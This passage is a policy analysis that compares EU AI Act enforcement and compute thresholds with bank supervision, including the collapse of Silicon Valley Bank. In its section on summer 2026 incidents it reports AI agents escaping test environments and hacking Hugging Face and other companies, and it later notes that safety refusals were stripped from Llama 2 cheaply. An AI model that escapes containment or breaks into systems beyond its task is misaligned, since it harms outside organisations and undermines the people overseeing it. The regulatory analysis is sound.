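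The same maximum applies to a provider that gives misleading information, ignores a request for documents or refuses access for an evaluation. Christoph puts the maximum for these failures lower, at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such limit. For the company with €10 billion in turnover, the difference is €200 million. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that each of these failures can be fined on its own. The threat of a fine could be useful, because the AI Office and its outside evaluators have struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, The Next Web reports.

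The procedure for a fine has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can request documents and evaluate the model before this step.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
3. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings cite, with trade secrets removed, while a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the unredacted file.
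4. The Commission decides whether to impose a fine. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and take account of the provider's commitments under the Code of Practice.
5. The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the decision was based on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

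The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. For a breach that ended in July 2026, a request in October 2026 would move the deadline to October 2031, and further requests could extend it to July 2036. Court proceedings can extend it further. The Commission can therefore wait for evidence, but a fine in 2031 would concern a model that the company had probably retired years before.

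The Commission's experience with online platforms suggests that cases take a long time. It opened its first Digital Services Act case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

### A bank supervisor's other options

The ECB does not need to prove that a bank has done anything wrong. Under the 2013 regulation that created the SSM, it can act if it has evidence that a bank is likely to breach its requirements within the next 12 months, or if the bank's risk management or capital is inadequate for its risks. It can then:

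- stop the bank paying dividends or limit its bonuses
- make it shrink or sell a business that is too risky
- require more frequent reports
- remove board members who are not fit for the job

In 2024, the ECB required the Austrian bank Raiffeisen to speed up its withdrawal from Russia. The bank was solvent and was licensed to operate in Russia, but the ECB was concerned about what could happen if it stayed.

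EU law also provides for early intervention if a bank's position is deteriorating quickly. The supervisor can make the bank carry out its recovery plan, replace its senior managers or appoint a temporary administrator to run it. As a last resort, the supervisor can withdraw the bank's licence. The ECB withdrew the licence of AAB Bank, a small Austrian bank, in 2019 over poor governance and repeated failures to guard against money laundering.

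The ECB can also impose periodic penalties for each day that a bank fails to obey a decision. The maximum is 5% of average daily turnover per day, for up to six months. A bank with a yearly turnover of €10 billion could pay almost €1.4 million a day. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalties in describing how to set the amount, but it expressly authorises only fines and gives no daily rate, so it is unclear whether the Commission can charge an AI provider by the day.

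The AI Act has no equivalent to bank supervisors' powers to remove managers or limit dividends. Having a model withdrawn is the closest thing to losing a banking licence, but the provider can go on selling its other models. For a company with only one important model, withdrawal could be as disastrous as losing a licence.

### Why the ECB's fines are small

The ECB's income from penalties in 2025 was €28.5 million, about 4% of what it charged banks in supervisory fees. It can fine a bank up to 10% of its yearly turnover, or twice what the bank gained from the breach, which is a much higher legal maximum than the AI Act's.

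The ECB's *Annual Report on sanctioning activities in the SSM in 2025* (2026) gives a wider total of €57.15 million in fines, the highest in at least six years. This total includes fines by national authorities but excludes periodic penalties. More than half of it came from fines of €15 million each on two significant banks, which followed ECB requests to national authorities. Over half of all penalties concerned internal governance.

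Of the 219 proceedings that ended in a penalty, 139 were against individuals and only ten against significant banks. The largest fine on an individual was €200,000, and authorities temporarily banned three people from their roles in banks. The ECB cannot punish individuals itself, so it has to ask national authorities to open a case. Article 101 of the AI Act applies only to providers, so if an executive ignored a safety team's warning, any fine under it would fall on the company.

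Supervision can be strong even when fines are small, because the supervisor has other ways to make bad practice expensive. Suppose the ECB raises the Pillar 2 requirement of a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets by 0.2 percentage points because its risk controls are weak. The bank then needs another €200 million of capital. Unlike a fine, this money stays with the bank, but if capital costs 8 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the increase costs the bank €16 million a year. That is slightly more than either of the two largest fines of 2025, and the bank pays it every year until it fixes the problem.

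Banks also deal with the same supervisor for as long as they hold a licence, so they often comply without a penalty. In March 2020, the ECB issued a non-binding recommendation that banks stop paying dividends during the pandemic, and most did.

A low total of fines could also mean that a supervisor is too timid, as the European Court of Auditors' criticism of the ECB's capital requirements suggests. The total alone is therefore not enough to tell whether few fines were needed or the supervisor was reluctant to impose them.

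The AI Office has no such adjustable requirement. For measures stronger than a conversation with a provider but short of withdrawing its model, it has to rely mainly on safeguards, binding commitments and fines. If its fines were as small as the ECB's, they would have little effect on a company with billions in revenue.

### The summer 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Foo (2026), reporting for Reuters, Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them before announcing the incidents publicly. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned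 of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not pass on what it knew.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers two days after that briefing. By early September it had sent its first requests for information about safety and security, without naming the recipients. It asked how companies protect models against theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It did not ask every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

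On 18 September, Google disclosed a similar incident. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the test. The model got into the systems of three real companies.

On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The experts warned that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

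On 14 October, Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews also reported that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents that the AI Office had found insufficient.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced that it had opened a case or found an infringement.

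### Whether the Act covers testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes from its scope research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

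Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test, and he thinks lawmakers never envisaged this problem. The Act's definitions support his reading. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, as Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* shows, and OpenAI was not supplying Hugging Face with anything.

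A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to give some authority power over these tests, but the Commission's position is a weak reading of Article 2(8), which depends on whether a company has placed a model on the market, not on where the damage occurs.

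Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but that hardly fits the definition.

The Commission has a better argument if the models were already on the market. The exemption covers only work before a model reaches the market, and the Commission treats versions from the same large pre-training run as one model. If an agent ran on a new version of a model that Europeans were already using, the provider would struggle to call the test pre-market research. The outcome may depend on technical details that the companies have given the AI Office but not the public.

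Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that come from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that this duty does not begin until the Act applies to the model. Both signed the Code, which commits them to managing risks during development, but breaching the Code does not automatically break the law.

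The Act may also cover some unreleased models because of how companies use them internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. A recital in the Act supports this view by exempting purely internal use only if it is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. A company that relied on an unreleased model to run a public service could therefore be covered. The argument is weaker for a model that a company is only testing.

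Timing is another difficulty, because the incidents took place after the duties began to apply but before the Commission gained the power to fine on 2 August 2026. The companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that predates that power. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor containment or risk assessment had continued after that date.

The Commission's safest course would be to investigate the models each company sells in the EU and use the incidents as evidence about that company's security and risk assessment. Such a case would not establish whether the Act covers a model that never reaches the market. Lawmakers could settle that question by amending Article 2(8) so that the Act covers tests of systemic-risk models that could harm outsiders.

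### The same accident at a bank

Suppose a bank tests new payment software and accidentally sends €50 million of real transfers to other banks. The software is not on sale and no customer has used it. The ECB could still ask for the records, inspect the bank's IT department and require the bank to stop the tests until it had separated them from the live payment system. If the accident exposed weak controls, the ECB could also raise the bank's capital requirement.

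The ECB could do all this because the bank's licence brings its internal systems and risk controls under ECB supervision. The bank could not argue that the software was still in development. It might dispute whether the ECB's response was proportionate, but it would have to comply in the meantime unless the ECB or a court suspended the decision.

The ECB could not have ordered an independent software company to stop its tests if the company had caused the same accident before any bank bought its product.

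## How thresholds for closer oversight are raised or outgrown

Firms can drop out of a tier of closer oversight because lawmakers raise the threshold, as the United States did for banks in 2018. They can also drop out while the threshold stays the same, if what it measures no longer reflects the risk. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has this problem, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation.

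### From $50 billion to $250 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for capital, liquidity, stress tests and resolution planning for every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply any of the standards to groups with $100 billion to $250 billion.

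Inflation and growth do not explain such a large increase. The American economy grew by about 37% in nominal terms between 2010 and 2018, which would have justified a threshold of about $69 billion. Congress had decided that medium-sized banks needed less oversight, not just that the old figure was out of date.

In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories with different requirements. Category I is for G-SIBs. The other three start at $700 billion, $250 billion and $100 billion in assets, though a bank can enter a higher category because of other indicators, such as its business abroad or its reliance on short-term funding from financial markets.

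### What Silicon Valley Bank escaped

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, roughly tripled in size in two years. It passed $100 billion in assets in 2021 and had about $209 billion at the end of 2022. Its size put it in Category IV, the lightest category of enhanced supervision. Many of that category's requirements applied only after long transition periods, so the bank grew faster than its obligations did.

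The Federal Reserve later compared what applied to SVB with what the earlier rules would have required:

| Requirement | Rules that applied to SVB | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | Due in 2024 | 2020, then every year |
| The bank's own stress tests | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress | None yet, with a reduced version due in late 2023 | Full requirement |
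| Paper losses on bonds available for sale | Not counted in capital | Deducted from capital |
| Resolution plan for the parent company | None | From July 2019, or later with an extension |

SVB had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that about 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit. In March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee, and the authorities closed the bank on 10 March, when they expected withdrawal requests for another $100 billion.

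The government then protected all of SVB's depositors to stop runs on other banks. Lawmakers had moved SVB out of the strictest tiers, but it still posed a systemic risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* suggests that this risk came from such contagion and not from SVB's links to other banks.

In April 2023, a Federal Reserve review team led by Michael Barr mainly concluded that SVB's managers had failed to control its risks, and that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little about the ones they found. The team also concluded that looser rules after 2018 had lowered standards and made supervision less assertive (Federal Reserve, 2023).

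### Whether the earlier rules would have saved it

RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes Barr's team as writing that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". But the team also wrote that they would probably have made SVB more resilient.

The Federal Reserve's figures support this caution. Under the full liquidity requirement, SVB would have been about $14 billion short of liquid assets in February 2023. That extra $14 billion would have covered a tenth of the $140 billion that depositors withdrew or were about to request. In February, the month before it failed, SVB would have met the reduced liquidity requirement that was due to apply to it later that year.

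The rules on paper losses would have reduced SVB's capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% at the end of 2022, still well above its requirement. SVB had a much larger loss, about $15 billion, on bonds it intended to hold until they matured. That loss exceeded its $13.7 billion of CET1 capital, but the earlier rules excluded it too. Earlier stress tests might not have helped either, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios in those years assumed very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

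Some observers therefore think the bank's real problems, interest-rate risk and deposits that could leave quickly, were a matter for the ordinary supervision that every bank receives. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts that managers and supervisors failed, but names inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions as the third main cause, instead of the looser rules that Barr's team blamed.

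However, the earlier rules would have started to apply years before the run. SVB would have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter and subtract its losses from its capital as they grew. Its managers might have raised money or sold bonds in early 2022, when that was still cheap. But the toughest of those rules would have applied because SVB had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure, and it might have stayed below that figure to avoid them. The full rules would probably have exposed the problem earlier, but they would not have saved the bank once the run had started.

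### A second review with a different conclusion

In September 2026 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, presented the preliminary findings of a review by the consultancy Starling. According to her summary, supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and they delayed because of a culture in which examiners thought doing nothing was safer for them personally, not because of the 2018 law. Starling's next interim review found that staff had done a good deal but had not solved the problem, because authority was divided between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports both sets of findings.

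Even if Starling is right about the delay, the looser rules may still have done harm, because the reason supervisors were slow does not show whether SVB should have held more capital and liquid assets. The preliminary report also mostly assesses three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve had not released the full text when Bowman presented the report, so outsiders could not check her summary.

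Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an "embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) argues that decisions by the Federal Reserve's own board made the failure possible. In a 2023 speech, Bowman had complained that Barr's report was "the product of one Board Member" (Federal Reserve, 2023). Each review began under an official with a known view on how strict the rules should be, which is a reason to trust the liquidity and capital figures more than either account of who was to blame.

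### Higher thresholds again in 2026

Bowman wants to raise the American thresholds again, this time in line with economic growth. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that this would move five banks out of Category III and take two others below the large-bank threshold altogether. Applied to the three main thresholds, an increase of 41.8% gives:

| Current threshold | After a 41.8% increase |
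|---|---|
| $100 billion | $142 billion |
| $250 billion | $355 billion |
| $700 billion | $993 billion |

证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that the Federal Reserve was considering raising the top threshold to nearly $1 trillion and some of the $100 billion thresholds to nearly $150 billion. Only Congress can change others, including the $250 billion threshold above which banks must meet the enhanced standards. Banks say that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year. Critics fear the plan will encourage mergers and so increase systemic risk.

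As of 1 December the proposal was still in development. It would also update the thresholds every five years. These updates are easier to defend than the 2018 increase, because a fixed dollar threshold eventually covers banks that have not grown relative to the economy. The regulators also said in 2019 that they would review the thresholds periodically, as *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) points out. A bank of SVB's final size would still be above $150 billion.

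Other proposals cannot be explained by growth. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its "heightened standards" on risk management from $50 billion to $700 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8, according to PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025).

American regulators have also relaxed the leverage rule for the largest banks. G-SIBs used to need capital worth 5% of their total exposures. They now need 3% plus half of their international surcharge, so a bank with a surcharge of 2.5%, such as JPMorgan Chase, needs 4.25%. Bowman says that banks are using the extra room to buy more US government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). This should help the bond market, but SVB showed that bonds with almost no risk of default can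 still lose a lot of value.

Under a March 2026 proposal that responds to SVB's failure, banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets would have to count most paper gains and losses on bonds available for sale in their capital, with five years to adjust (Orrick, 2026). The proposal would not cover bonds that a bank holds to maturity, where SVB had its largest losses. The same package would apply its most detailed capital calculations only to banks in Categories I and II (Debevoise, 2026), whereas the abandoned 2023 plan would have applied them from $100 billion. The OCC (2026) expects overall capital to fall modestly but stay well above its level before the 2008 crisis.

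The EU is simplifying its bank rules too, but has so far been less willing to shrink the top tier. In December 2025 the ECB recommended merging several overlapping capital buffers into two and letting more small banks use simpler rules, without making banks less resilient. The €30 billion threshold for direct ECB supervision has not changed since 2013. Prices have risen by more than a quarter since then, so the threshold is now lower in real terms.

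### Who can change the 10^25 figure

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the computation threshold by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission is supposed to use this power when better algorithms or more efficient hardware mean that the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

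As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have used the power, and the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. Hacker and colleagues say the threshold is already under scrutiny for revision, because progress in reinforcement learning and efficiency has made it less reliable for identifying the riskiest models.

The Commission would first have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that a given amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, which is a reason to lower a computation threshold. But if models just above the threshold turn out to be fairly harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself, that would be a reason to raise it.

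### Bigger training runs and cheaper ones

The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, a developer that used 10^25 FLOP in one year would use 1.6 × 10^26 two years later. Smaller companies also train models above the threshold as chips get cheaper. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold to shorten its list of models, fourfold annual growth would cancel the effect in about 20 months.

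Efficiency works in the opposite direction. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is at three times the threshold, so the law presumes that it belongs in the top tier. Later, a second company finds training methods that are ten times as efficient. It gets a model of equal ability from 100 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens:

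6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The second model is at less than a third of the threshold. If the first model could guide someone through making a pathogen, so could the second, but its provider does not have to notify the Commission, assess systemic risks or report serious incidents under Article 55. The Commission could still designate the second model, but it would have to find out about the model and show that its capabilities or impact justified designation.

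Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency would take a little over two years.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would catch the second model, but it would also catch many weaker ones from companies that had not discovered the new methods. A model can also lose its high-impact status when newer models overtake it, so even a perfect test of ability might leave the second model out of the tier. Leaving it out would be reasonable if society had learned to cope with the danger, but a mistake if the instructions for the pathogen still worked.

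Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, lowers the figure further. Suppose a strong model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model with 100 billion parameters then trains on three trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total for the smaller model is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Much of the smaller model's ability comes from the stronger model, but the Commission does not count the computation used to train the stronger model, even if that was 10^26 FLOP.

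A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a thousand tokens. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning before it answers, it uses a thousand times as much and may solve a much harder problem. Its training computation stays the same, so the added capability does not bring it closer to the threshold.

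### Companies that modify a model

The European Commission's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model has similar weaknesses. A company that modifies the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP normally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP.

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original developer used, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify this model would therefore become a provider only if it could not determine the original figure, which gives companies a good reason to ask for it.

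A simple rule like this spares thousands of businesses that adapt a model to their own documents or customers. But the computation used in a modification is a poor guide to how much danger it adds. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the trained refusals from Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Doing the same to a far more capable model would take much less than a third of its training computation. A company that used a tenth of the original computation to make a model much better at hacking would also stay well below a third.

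The original provider still has its own duties, but once it has published a model's weights, it cannot control how others modify them. A better rule might also depend on whether the modification materially raises the model's dangerous capabilities or removes its safeguards. Companies would have to test for this, which is harder than adding up their computation. The condition would therefore suit modifications of systemic-risk models better than those of ordinary models.

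### Alternatives to computation

Heim and Koessler think effective computation, which adjusts for efficiency, is a better measure of risk. In the example, the efficient model would count as 3 × 10^24 × 10, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the older one. The factor of ten would be hard to determine because someone would have to estimate it by comparing models, it might differ between coding and biology, and developers keep their best methods secret.

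Regulators could also test capabilities directly. This comes closest to measuring what the Act is meant to address, but it requires good tests, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore keep the computation threshold and add capability tests as computation becomes a worse guide to risk.

Different thresholds for different kinds of model would help address specialised dangers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest ESM3 protein model, at about 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the biological threshold but is far below the EU's. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

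Other approaches base thresholds on reach or on characteristics of the company. Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better than the AI Act. The Digital Services Act's top tier starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its fullest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, would instead regulate companies that spend very large sums on AI research, which would be much closer to bank supervision.

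A company-level threshold would prevent a large developer from leaving the tier by training its next model with less compute, but it would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's. It would also require new legislation in the EU, because Article 51 of the AI Act classifies models rather than companies. Adding a capability benchmark would be easier, since the Commission already has the power to do it.

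### What the 2026 amendment postponed

So far EU lawmakers have relaxed the AI Act mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not for the top tier of models. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* summarises the Digital Omnibus, which delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems built into products such as lifts and toys from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delays was that standards and other support for companies were not ready.

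The amendment also narrows the high-risk category. An AI feature that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer triggers the high-risk duties if its failure would not endanger health or safety. This resembles the American changes of 2018 because it removes products from the category instead of giving their makers more time.

The amendment enlarged the AI Office's role and did not postpone or weaken the duties in Article 55. Those duties already applied and affected only a handful of large companies, most of which had signed the Code of Practice, so there was less to gain from delaying them. The amendment also did not fix the computation threshold, although lawmakers were already revising the Act.

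### How far the bank record predicts the AI one

The political history of the bank thresholds is a fairly good guide to how the AI threshold might change. Congress loosened the American rules eight years after Dodd-Frank, during a period without a major bank failure. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules less than a week before most of them were due to apply. Companies near a threshold will always have a reason to call it outdated, and they will sometimes be right. The Commission could raise the AI threshold more easily than Congress raised the one for banks, because it would not need a new law. It may be tempted to, since it is under pressure to support European AI companies and avoid disputes with Washington. The AI incidents of summer 2026 make raising the threshold harder to justify for now.

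The history of bank thresholds is a poor guide to how the EU's computation threshold for AI models will become outdated. Growth and inflation push banks above a fixed dollar threshold, and regulators can correct for that with published statistics. The computation threshold becomes outdated in two ways at once, because larger training runs push more models above it while better methods let some equally dangerous models stay below it. There is no official index for correcting it, and no single new number can solve both problems.

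A transition as slow as SVB's is also less likely under the EU rules. SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021 and would not have had its first official stress test until 2024, whereas the Article 55 duties apply as soon as a new model meets the condition for the tier. The main exception is older models, which have until August 2027 to comply.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and did nothing else, both models in the example would fall below it, and the change would resemble what Congress did in 2018. If it also added a benchmark for dangerous capabilities, it could exclude large but harmless models and still cover the efficient one.
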